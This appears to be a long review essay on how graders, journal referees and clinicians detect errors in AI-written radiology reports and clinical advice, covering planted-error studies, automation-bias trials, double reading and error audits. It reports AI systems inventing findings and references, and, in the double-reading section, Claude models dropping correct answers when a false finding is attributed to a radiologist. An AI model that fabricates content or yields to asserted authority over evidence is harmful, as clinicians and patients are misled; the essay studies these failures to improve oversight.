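Researchers can measure what graders miss only if they know how many errors there were to find. Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *RadMatch*, while testing software that scores radiology reports. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, write three altered versions of each of 100 chest and abdominal CT reports. The model changed the style and planted between zero and seven errors per version, 1,072 in all. Two of four radiologists compared each version with the original report, without knowing how many errors to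 expect.

Two radiologists read each version, so there were 2,144 opportunities to log a planted error. The radiologists logged 1,582 errors, or 74% of that number. This only approximates a detection rate, because nobody matched the logged errors to the planted ones. A reader may have counted two planted errors as one, or logged a difference that the model introduced by accident. Accidental differences seem to have been rare, since the radiologists logged only three errors in 32 readings of the 16 versions with no planted errors. At that rate, about 56 of the 1,582 logged errors would be accidental, and the rest would equal about 71% of the 2,144 opportunities.

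So radiologists who were looking for errors, with the correct report beside them, probably missed more than a quarter of them. They had no images, but they didn't need any to compare two texts. A clinician checking an AI draft during care has a harder job because there is no correct report to compare it with.

Claude had designed every planted error to be clinically significant, meaning that it would change treatment or follow-up, but the radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they logged as significant. Most of the logged errors were hallucinated findings, and the radiologists rated 71% of these insignificant. Corbière and colleagues explain that "an added finding is often benign". For example, a report that invents a simple kidney cyst is false, but a simple cyst needs no treatment.

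That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't distinguish hallucinations from other errors. If 57% of the 1,582 errors were hallucinations and 71% of those were insignificant, hallucinations account for about 640 of the roughly 1,120 insignificant errors. The other 480 came from about 680 omissions, wrong sizes, misplaced hedges and so on, which is also 71%, so the radiologists were equally lenient with both groups. The more likely cause is that they were asked "Would this change management?", which sets a high threshold for significance, and a fluent error can easily fall below it.

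A grader who considers only whether an error would change the next clinical decision will overlook later problems, such as a radiologist searching next year's scan for a cyst that the model invented. Even a benign invented finding is a warning to anyone evaluating the model, because the same fault could lead it to report a nonexistent tumour.

Graders also agree less about how many errors are significant than about how many there are. Corbière and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two readers rank the reports in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. Tau was 0.69 for the total number of errors and 0.40 for the number of significant ones. A study that reports only "clinically significant errors" is therefore using the less reproducible count.

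### Errors that no single report reveals

Graders who read one report at a time cannot detect some faults. Corbière and colleagues ran their software over reports from 13 CT models and found that one, Merlin, mentioned a hysterectomy in 84% of abdominal scans, and in 86% of those where the radiologist had described a prostate. A grader might accept the phrase in a woman's report and would probably treat it as an isolated error in a man's. Only a count over many reports shows that the model writes it almost regardless of the patient.

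Another model, CT-CHAT, reported atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) in 57% of the chest scans where the radiologist had reported it and in 49% of those where the radiologist hadn't. Atelectasis is common, so each report looks fine on its own, but the two rates are so close that the model's mention of it carries almost no information about whether the radiologist found it.

The researchers also compared the models with a fixed text that calls every scan normal. On CT, 38 of the 41 combinations of model and dataset made significantly more serious errors than this text. Some of those errors may be real findings that the radiologist left out, but on two of the datasets, even the most favourable result would match the fixed text only if between 43% and 69% of the unsupported claims were harmless or true. Few grading studies include such a baseline, and without one, graders can't tell whether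 a fixed text would have done better than the model.

When radiologists reviewed the software's verdicts on 60 reports, they confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted. But they saw each verdict before giving their own, so this figure shows how often they accepted the software's decisions, which is an easier test than matching an independent reading. They lowered 25 of its 100 "significant" ratings and added only three significant errors that it had missed. There may have been few left to find, or the radiologists may have searched less because they already had a list.

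### Satisfied physicians and invented references

Many studies simply ask physicians whether they find the output useful. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judgments reflect the output's quality. Five physicians at an Israeli hospital put 25 real treatment dilemmas to three systems: GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and OpenEvidence, a product for clinicians. They then submitted 25 new dilemmas and received four answers to each, three from the same systems and one from a human researcher. They were not told which answer came from which source. Separately, a researcher checked whether the references in the answers existed and were relevant.

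The physicians' median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in both stages, and it correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the quality of the references. They were no less satisfied with o1 than with OpenEvidence, even though about 65% of o1's references didn't exist and OpenEvidence invented none. By these figures, o1 accounted for nearly all of the 298 invented references in the study.

This result doesn't prove that physicians can't tell true answers from false ones, because Ben Shitrit and colleagues didn't measure clinical accuracy, as they acknowledge. An answer can give sound advice and cite an invented paper to support it. The questionnaire's eight items covered reliability, relevance, clarity, length and similar qualities, but none asked whether the references were real, and busy physicians generally don't look up citations unless asked to.

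Automation bias, the researchers' suggested explanation, fits the second stage poorly because the physicians didn't know which answers came from a machine. They rated the human answers somewhat higher for reliability, new information and clarity, so they may have noticed a difference. But the study made eight comparisons among 100 answers, and none of these three results would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for that many tests. Several authors work for the study's sponsor, although a blinded researcher who had no part in collecting the data analyzed it.

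The result supports the narrower conclusion that satisfaction scores don't reveal invented references. To find them, a developer has to pay someone to look up the references.

### Graders who can check the scan

Graders are more critical when they can compare the text with the evidence. In *MRI2Rep*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a model that writes reports on liver MRI scans. Two radiologists judged 100 reports, 40 from the AI and 60 originals, using only the images. They knew neither the source of each report nor the proportions. The researchers varied the wording of the sentence templates that the system fills in, to make the AI's reports harder to recognise.

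One radiologist accepted 75% of the AI reports and the other 70%, compared with 95% and 100% of the originals. So blinded experts could clearly separate the two groups. Because the sample is small, the 75% rate (30 of 40 reports) is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 86%.

Even so, the acceptance rate looks high compared with the model's accuracy. Li and colleagues also checked all 383 test cases automatically, comparing the type and location of each lesion with the original report. The F1 score, which combines the share of reported lesions that were right with the share of real lesions that the model found, was 29.4%. Part of the gap arises because F1 covers only patients with lesions, while the radiologists also graded healthy livers, and because F1 gives no credit for the right lesion in the neighbouring part of the liver. But the radiologists may also have been lenient, since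 a report could pass with the middle grade on a three-point scale.

The published kappa of 0.97 for agreement between the two radiologists can't be right if it refers to these grades. One accepted 30 AI reports and the other 28, so they disagreed on at least two. They accepted 57 and 60 of the originals, which adds at least three more disagreements. With five or more disagreements in 100 reports, kappa for accepting or rejecting can be at most about 0.77, and no unweighted kappa on the full scale can reach 0.95. Either the published kappa or the acceptance rates are wrong, or the kappa was calculated on different data.

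Li and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 judge the reports, and it accepted 61.8%. They take this as evidence that the model is stricter than the radiologists and therefore a safe substitute. But 61.8% is within the uncertainty range of the radiologists' 75%, and a stricter judge can still accept the dangerous reports.

### What journal referees can see

A referee for a medical journal normally receives a manuscript with tables and a few examples that the authors chose, but rarely the full set of outputs. The Med-Gemini preprint includes four chest X-ray reports and two head CT reports, while its graders read 606 and 92 respectively. Authors don't pick examples at random, but even if they did, and one report in ten contained an error, four reports would all be free of errors about two times in three (0.9⁴ = 0.66).

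A referee can catch errors in a paper's argument, such as an impossible kappa value, but mostly has to trust the authors about the outputs. Corbière and colleagues did better than most by releasing their altered reports and the radiologists' annotations to other researchers.

Referees also miss many weaknesses in what the manuscript does contain. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ* had already accepted and sent it to the journal's reviewers, who commented on an average of two. Hiding the authors' names didn't help the reviewers find more.

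Schroter, Black and colleagues ran a larger experiment, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008). They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 *BMJ* reviewers. Reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors on average in the first paper. Some reviewers then received training, which made little difference. The averages for the next two papers were 2.71 and 3.0.

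These figures probably understate how many errors reviewers can find, because someone who finds a fatal flaw in the randomisation can reject the paper on that basis and may not list the rest. The planted errors were flaws of method, which reviewers are used to looking for. None was a nonexistent body part in a sample output, so the detection rate for that could be higher or lower.

Adding referees helps, but they can still all miss the same major error. If each has a 29% chance (2.58/9) of finding a given error and they work independently, three referees will all miss it 36% of the time. Some errors are harder than others for everyone to find, so all three will miss the hard ones more often than that.

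Under CONSORT-AI, the reporting checklist for clinical trials of AI, authors should describe any analysis of the system's errors or explain why they did none. CLAIM, the checklist for studies of medical imaging, calls for an analysis of the cases that the system got wrong. But an error analysis can include only errors that somebody noticed. Tam and colleagues point out that these guidelines and two similar ones don't specifically cover how people should grade the output of language models. Their proposed framework, QUEST, includes fabrication among the 17 qualities that graders should consider.

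### How much a clean sample rules out

Suppose graders read 92 outputs, the number in Google's head CT study, and find no error of some particular kind. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that the sample contains no such error is (1 − *p*)⁹². This chance is 5% when *p* is 3.2%, or about one report in 31. Dividing 3 by the number of outputs gives a good approximation of that rate.

The calculation assumes that graders notice every error in the sample. If they catch only a share *s*, the chance that they find no errors in *n* outputs becomes (1 − *sp*)ⁿ, where *p* is the true error rate, and the highest plausible error rate rises by a factor of 1/*s*. The last column below uses 70% for *s*, roughly the rate at which radiologists logged planted errors when they had the correct report beside them.

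| Outputs graded, no errors found | Highest plausible rate, perfect graders | Highest plausible rate, graders who catch 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 22 (median study of decision support) | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| 92 (Google's head CT study) | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| 606 (Google's chest X-ray study) | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.14% |

At a hospital that performs 20,000 head CTs a year, 3.2% would be 640 faulty reports. Whether that is tolerable depends on the error, since an invented haemorrhage is far more serious than a misspelled structure.

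Recruiting more graders doesn't make up for having too few reports. Ten doctors who read the same 92 reports will miss fewer of the errors in them, but they can't find an error that occurs in none of them.

Rare groups of patients make the problem worse. In the liver study, 34% of the false lesions came from patients who had already had tumours destroyed with heat or a similar treatment, because the scars can look like live cancer. If a sample of 92 included five such patients and the model got all five right, its true error rate in that group could still be as high as 45%.

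## Experiments in which clinicians check wrong AI output

A grader reads an AI system's output only to find faults, while a clinician uses it to help diagnose a patient, with more cases waiting. To measure how often clinicians in this position reject wrong output, researchers plant errors in the AI's advice, or collect errors that a real system made, and record the clinicians' final decisions.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

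*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had simulated it, as *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

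Of the 12 mammograms with a wrong AI suggestion, inexperienced radiologists rated an average of two or three correctly, and very experienced radiologists five or six. Both groups rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right.

The gap between these results overstates how much a wrong suggestion lowers accuracy. The radiologists scored 80% with the correct answer on the screen, and the researchers never tested them without AI. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, also reports this limitation. The 12 mammograms may also have been harder than the others. A reader can also reject the AI's category and pick another wrong one, so not every wrong rating is an accepted suggestion.

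In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues tested subtler errors. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, unaware that the researchers had shifted 30% of a real AI system's recommendations by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of altered cases when they saw it before deciding, and revised their own reading towards it in 33.9% when they saw it afterwards.

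The table gives both experiments by experience. The middle figures for the Pesapane study follow from its totals.

| Experience | Dratsch and colleagues: correct rating, AI right | Correct rating, AI wrong | Pesapane and colleagues: followed wrong advice, AI first | Followed wrong advice, own reading first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Medium | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36.7% | 35.0% |
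| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 30.0% | 28.3% |

Experience helped clinicians catch wrong output in both experiments, but it was far from a guarantee. The second experiment had only two radiologists at each experience level, so the differences between levels could easily reflect the individuals rather than their experience. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 residents, also estimates that more training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90%, though its researchers want larger studies to confirm this.

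### Missed cancers and false marks

The type of error matters at least as much as experience. Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret 60 mammograms, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial system that marks suspicious areas. The study used errors the system actually made. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that on the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 normal mammograms it wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

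Readers can inspect a false mark and dismiss it, but an omission gives them nothing to check, which explains why false marks did less harm than omissions. It doesn't explain why readers did better with false marks than without AI. The marks carry a suspicion score, and low scores may have reassured readers. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did with AI, which scored the marked areas at 35% and 10%.

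Another possible explanation is that readers became less willing to recall women in the second round, which would have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity whatever the AI marked. Comparing their sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the AI did find would help test this.

The group also tracked the readers' eyes to see whether they looked less carefully where the AI had marked nothing. On cancers the AI had missed, readers made only slightly fewer fixations per second with AI (0.44) than without it (0.47). It is unclear where fixations were shorter, because AuntMinnie reports shorter fixations on the missed cancers, while the group's own conference abstract, *Automation bias in action* (2026), reports them on the false marks.

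### Faulty advice from language models

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ordinary recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

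Physicians offered sound advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those offered flawed advice in three cases and sound advice in three others. If the second group did as well as the first on the sound cases, it was right on only about 62% of the flawed ones (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). Roughly 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so physicians who read a wrong recommendation probably did even worse.

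Training did not fully protect these physicians from bad AI advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unknown whether the training helped at all. It also had no group without AI, so the difference between groups combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice.

Some other experiments do measure clinicians' unaided accuracy as a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites one with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made accuracy significantly lower than it was without aid, while correct ones greatly improved it.

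The most informative experiment, reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), recorded each physician's own answer to every question before showing the AI's. The researchers built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks and gives an answer with citations. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, they saw CORA's choice and its sources, rated whether each source supported that choice, and could then change their answer. The invitation didn't mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

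The published counts are detailed enough to reconstruct what happened to all 736 decisions:

| | Decisions | Physician correct alone | Physician correct after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

CORA helped a lot overall, and 37 of the 46 physicians improved. But when CORA was wrong, physicians abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers they had given before seeing its answer, and none of the 44 who started out wrong ended up right.

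Physicians were much more likely to keep their own correct answer when they thought none of the sources supported CORA's wrong answer (23 of 25 cases) than when they thought at least one did (8 of 23). A source can discuss the right disease and the right drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question, and citing such a source makes a wrong answer look verified.

These numbers are small, and the citations may not have caused the physicians to change their minds. A physician who found CORA's answer convincing for some other reason might also have read its sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right, because they measured the physicians' ratings but did not vary the citations.

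### AI drafts that saved time or helped readers

Other researchers have found little sign of harm. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had one radiologist and two residents report on 20 chest CT scans. They started some reports from a standard template for a normal scan and others from a draft GPT-4 wrote. Half of the drafts contained one to three planted errors.

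The drafts cut the median reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds. An independent radiologist then reviewed the signed reports and found about eight clinically significant errors in the 30 that began as drafts (0.27 per report) and about 11 in the other 29 (0.38 per report). Counts this small are compatible with anything from 70% fewer errors with drafts to 75% more.

Acosta and colleagues don't report how many planted errors the readers caught, but their figures allow an estimate. About 15 of the 30 draft-based reports would have started with two errors each, or 30 errors in total. At most eight of those survived in a form that the reviewer considered significant. So the readers fixed at least 22, or roughly three-quarters, unless some survived but were too minor to count. Several authors, including the senior one, have ties to a company that works on radiology AI.

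Some studies find that AI drafts make readers more accurate. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a study in which preliminary AI reports on chest X-rays cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Sensitivity for a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest) rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. That study's corresponding author worked for the model's developer.

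In the prospective study *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists edited AI drafts or wrote their own reports on the same patients. The edited drafts scored higher for quality than the reports they wrote themselves (4.36 vs. 4.12) and agreed slightly better with reviewers (4.30 vs. 4.14). A senior radiologist revised every report before it went out, a safeguard that many proposed uses of AI drafts would remove.

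EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a study of five radiologists. Three of them worked 6 to 17 seconds faster per case with AI, but overall accuracy didn't improve. Some pairings of a radiologist with an AI system did worse on nodules and on fluid around the lungs because of extra false positives. Four of the five radiologists still felt more confident.

Physicians outside radiology don't always copy the AI either. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes whether a chatbot had assisted the consultation, and did hardly better than chance. This suggests that physicians weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but it provides little evidence about errors. If the chatbot's assessment was usually what the physician would have written anyway, copied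 notes would look the same.

### Why the two groups of studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which cases researchers count. Dratsch and Pesapane measured performance on cases where the AI was wrong, while studies of drafts usually average over all cases. In the CORA experiment, physicians gained about 16 percentage points on the questions that CORA got right and lost about 18 on those it got wrong. They improved on average because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong.

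With those two rates, it is possible to estimate how bad the AI would have to be before it did harm on average. If *w* is the share of wrong answers, the average change in percentage points is

16.1 × (1 − *w*) − 18.5 × *w*.

The gain is zero when *w* is about 47%. CORA was wrong in 12.5% of decisions, which gives a gain of about 12 points. At 30%, the share in the mammogram experiments, the gain would be about 6 points, and at 50%, the share in the Pakistani trial, it would be a small loss. The estimate assumes that physicians would react the same way to a worse system, but they would probably learn to distrust it.

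Error rates of 30% or 50% are higher than a hospital should accept, but the rates in real drafts are sometimes not much lower. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, cites a large study in which readers found omissions in 18.5% of AI-written chest X-ray reports and 17.8% of reports written by radiologists.

The AI's correct outputs also differ between studies. Acosta's team built its drafts from the findings in the original radiologists' reports, so a draft without planted errors was close to a second expert opinion. A real model that missed a nodule would have left it out of the draft, probably with no other sign that something was missing.

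Readers' expectations may also affect whether they catch wrong output. Dratsch's radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions in a row, and neither Pesapane nor Chanda warned readers about wrong advice. Acosta, by contrast, told readers to review the images and edit the text until it was accurate. None of these experiments compared warned with unwarned readers, so it is hard to know how much expectations mattered.

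Average results can also hide the fact that software helps some readers and harms others. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an analysis of older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from normal tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best. A study of junior radiologists may therefore find a benefit where a study of specialists would find harm.

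### Double reading and shared information

Medicine had a version of this problem before AI. In breast screening, two readers often examine each mammogram, and a third person or a panel may settle disagreements. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018) studied 805,206 women in England in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*. Double reading found more cancers and recalled fewer women than a single reader would have. But the benefit seems to depend on whether the readers can see each other's decisions, according to *Double reading in breast cancer screening*, a review for policy-makers by Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2020).

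Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed data on 1,119,191 women from 43 English centres and found that second readers were more likely to agree with a recall when they could see the first reader's decision. Only disagreements go to arbitration, so a wrong decision that the second reader copies misses the review that might have corrected it. Centres that hid the first decision had a slightly higher positive predictive value, but they may have differed in other ways.

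A second reader catches fewer of the first reader's misses when the two tend to make the same errors, as a made-up example shows. Suppose each reader misses 20% of cancers. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 4% of cancers. In practice, some cancers are harder for everyone. If each reader misses 5% of the easier half and 35% of the harder half, each still misses 20% overall, but both miss 6.3%. If the second reader also sees the first reader's result and adopts it in 35% of cases, both miss 11.1%.

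The CORA experiment shows the same pattern. If the physicians' errors had been unrelated to CORA's, both would have been wrong in about 27 of the 736 decisions. Both were wrong in 44 before the physicians saw CORA's answers, because some questions were hard for people and software alike, and in 61 afterwards. About half of the increase from 27 to 61 comes from this shared difficulty, and half from the physicians seeing CORA's answers.

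A clinician who edits an AI draft is in a similar position to a second reader who can see the first report. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* compares the job to that of a senior radiologist who corrects a trainee's report. Editing can work well for a slip in wording, which the clinician would probably spot either way, but it protects least when the draft leaves something out. In the pooled analysis of rereadings of scans described earlier, second readers found far fewer major discrepancies when they could see the first report.

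Independent readers add a great deal because each notices different things, as the MAIRA-X reviewers did. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), apparently an account of the same review, counts their corrections to the AI-written reports. If every correction was valid and equally easy to notice, these counts imply that each radiologist caught only about 19% of the errors. The true share is probably higher, because some corrections were matters of taste.

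A second reading by another AI model isn't automatically independent. Roy and colleagues had Claude models answer yes-or-no questions about medical images, then gave them a false finding. The newest model, Opus 5, changed its correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the text attributed the finding to a radiologist, and in 1 of 13 when the text attributed it to an analysis tool. The test was small and the two messages differed in more than their source, but a hospital that uses one model to check another should probably hide the first result until the second model has answered.

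### Remedies that researchers have measured

Having clinicians make their own reading before they see the AI's has had little measured effect on whether they reject wrong advice. In the Pesapane study, radiologists who read first went along with wrong advice in 61 of 180 cases, compared with 65 of 180 for those who saw the AI first. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because a radiologist who sees the AI first may choose the same wrong category without being influenced by it. Chanda's physicians also answered first, and they still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers.

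Having a clinician read the case before seeing the AI's output may still be worthwhile, because it leaves a record of what the clinician thought. A colleague can then review the cases where the clinician changed a reading after seeing the output. The order may not matter much for overall diagnostic performance. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. The physician and AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either arrangement.

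Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the AI, have had mixed results. In the Pesapane study, they cut the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice from 36.1% to 17.8% when the advice came before their own reading, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came after. The least experienced readers improved the most. But the radiologists apparently saw the heatmaps only after reading the same mammograms twice, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

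The way Pesapane's team planted the errors could also have made the heatmaps more helpful. The researchers altered the AI's recommendation, so if the heatmap still reflected the system's original analysis, the two could contradict each other and alert a careful reader. When a real system misreads an image, its heatmap comes from the same misreading. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which clinicians' accuracy dropped to 61.7% when they were shown systematically biased AI predictions. Accuracy was 63.9% when explanations were added, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

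According to RSNA, the radiology society that publishes the journal, Dratsch suggests showing users how probable each output is and making them feel accountable for their decisions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of something close to the first idea. In the trial, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Some physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians' (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

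This is the best evidence so far that a warning can help, as long as it flags the right cases. The rating came from three other language models, which should fairly easily detect errors that researchers plant in one model's text. But a mistake that all the models share would get a favorable rating, and physicians might then trust it more than they would have without the rating.

### How many errors reach the record

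The experiments measure how many wrong outputs clinicians catch, but a hospital also needs to know how many wrong outputs there are. A simple estimate combines the two:

errors reaching the record = error rate × share not caught.

The following figures are an illustration and don't come from any study.

| For every 1,000 outputs | Errors produced | Share caught | Errors reaching the record |
|---|---|---|---|
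| Weaker model | 50 (5%) | 60% | 20 |
| Better model | 10 (1%) | 30% | 7 |
| Better model, nobody checks | 10 (1%) | 0% | 10 |

Clinicians catch half as large a share of the better model's errors as of the weaker model's, but only about a third as many errors get through because the better model makes fewer. Even if clinicians stopped checking the better model's output, half as many errors would get through as with the weaker model and checking. An experiment that measured only the share of errors caught would make the better model look more dangerous.

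A modest improvement in the model could let more errors through. If the new model's error rate were 3% and clinicians caught 30% of its errors, 21 errors per 1,000 outputs would get through, one more than with the weaker model. If clinicians checked nothing, the new model would need an error rate of 2% to match the weaker model's rate after checking.

Clinicians are likely to catch a smaller share of AI errors as models improve. Someone who has read hundreds of sound drafts has less reason to look hard at the next one, and the remaining errors may be subtler. Clinicians may also have less time to find them. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, the median time to report a normal chest X-ray fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes another prospective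 study, of 18,680 chest X-rays, in which AI saved time only on those it classified as normal, a group that would include any X-ray where it missed a tumour.

Like exam accuracy, the formula treats all errors alike, so seven missed haemorrhages would score better than 20 harmless slips. It also leaves out errors that clinicians make when the AI is right. In the CORA experiment, 12.5% of the AI's answers were wrong and the physicians gave a wrong final answer on 66% of those, so the formula gives about 83 errors per 1,000 decisions. The physicians actually made 174 errors per 1,000. The other 91 occurred when CORA was right, mostly because physicians stuck to their own wrong answers. Without CORA, they made 292 errors per 1,000.

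## Error audits of medical text, by people and by software

To estimate how many errors reach patients' records, a hospital needs to know how often its documents are wrong and how often clinicians notice. An error audit measures how often they are wrong. Auditors search a set of finished documents and classify the errors they find using a fixed list of types. In a careful audit, two people read every document independently and then settle their disagreements, a step called adjudication. The result is usually the share of documents with at least one error.

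That share depends on the audit's design. Auditors don't count types of error that aren't on their list. If they can't see the image or hear the conversation a document is based on, they find only the errors that show in its wording.

### The Kunming audit

Wang and colleagues ran an audit of this kind on 95,582 real radiology reports from a hospital in Kunming. Two radiologists with 18 and 21 years of experience labelled every report, along with 44,839 more from a second hospital. They used five categories of error: a finding that appears in only one of the report's two parts, a contradiction between the parts, the wrong side of the body, a wrong word, and other slips such as incorrect units or numbering.

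Junior radiologists had written the reports, and senior colleagues had reviewed them as part of normal work. After that review, 4.6% of the reports still contained an error.

Based on the published agreement figures, both radiologists flagged about 3,800 of the Kunming reports before they conferred, and they disagreed on about 1,980 others. The final count after adjudication was 4,431. If they kept every report that both had flagged, they accepted about 630 of the disputed reports and dropped about 1,350. A single annotator would typically have reported nearly the same error rate (about 5%), because hundreds of wrong flags would have roughly offset hundreds of missed errors.

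Adjudication can't recover an error that both people missed. The fastest radiologist in a later part of the study took 56 seconds per report. At that pace, reading all 140,421 reports would take nearly 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work, so both people very likely missed some of the same errors. Any real error that only the model found would have counted as a false alarm.

### Finding an error and naming it

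Wang and colleagues then compared Qwen3 with three other radiologists on 300 reports that all contained errors, 335 in total. The radiologists had 10, 6 and 3 years of experience, and they correctly classified 67%, 53% and 45% of the errors. Qwen3 correctly classified 96%.

Readers got credit for an error only if they noticed it and assigned it to the right type. For example, if the description mentions a clear fracture line and the conclusion says there is no definite fracture, a radiologist who spots this but classifies it as an omission, because the fracture is missing from the conclusion, gets no credit. The least experienced radiologist, who scored 45%, may therefore have noticed more than 45% of the errors. The test had no error-free reports, so it also can't show how many false alarms the radiologists would have raised.

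In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted 64 errors in 100 Chinese reports. Twelve radiologists found between 36% and 94% of the errors, with residents at the bottom of the range and senior radiologists at the top. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an older test in which senior radiologists caught 89% of planted errors, less experienced radiologists 80%, and GPT-4 83%.

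Qwen3 found only 33% of 127 planted errors in the first round of Shen's study, whereas in Kunming it flagged 99% of the reports that had an error. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, and they gave it different errors to find. Shen's included Chinese characters swapped for others that sound the same. The prompt also affects results. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, improved its score from 61% to 84% when the researchers added six example reports to its prompt. A hospital would need to test Qwen3 on its own reports before relying on either result.

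### How a text-only audit would treat the "basilar ganglia"

The Kunming radiologists and Qwen3 checked reports without seeing the images. An auditor using their list of errors would mark "basilar ganglia" in Med-Gemini's "old left basilar ganglia infarct" as a wrong word, because no such body part exists. The auditor might also mark the report's later denial of any infarction as a contradiction. The auditor would accept "left", because nothing else in the report puts the damage on the right, and would accept the infarct whether or not it was on the scan.

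This method would also miss the invented sinus thickening in Google's other example, the report Google labelled incorrect. That report could easily end up with fewer flagged errors than the one Google considered right.

A language model might not flag "basilar ganglia" as an error. If Google is right that the phrase is a common dictation mistake, a model trained on reports that contain it may have learned to accept it.

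AI-written visit notes have the same mix of obvious and hard-to-spot errors. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language clinic where the software turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). It also once wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient described a history of cancer. A reader would question plant care in a medication list, but the chemotherapy advice looks like something a doctor might have said.

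### False alarms when errors are rare

Hospitals can't afford to have two senior radiologists reread everything, so the practical question is whether software can point them to the right reports. About 90% of Qwen3's flags in Kunming were right, but only about half would be if errors were ten times rarer. In general, if *e* is the share of reports with an error, *s* the checker's sensitivity and *c* its specificity, the share of flags that are right is

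*se* / (*se* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *e*)).

The table applies this formula to Qwen3's approximate specificity in Kunming (99.5%) and to two less specific checkers, with sensitivity at 99% throughout.

| Reports with an error | Flags that are right, specificity 99.5% | Specificity 92.5% | Specificity 82% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 91% | 39% | 21% |
| 1.4% | 74% | 16% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 6% | 3% |

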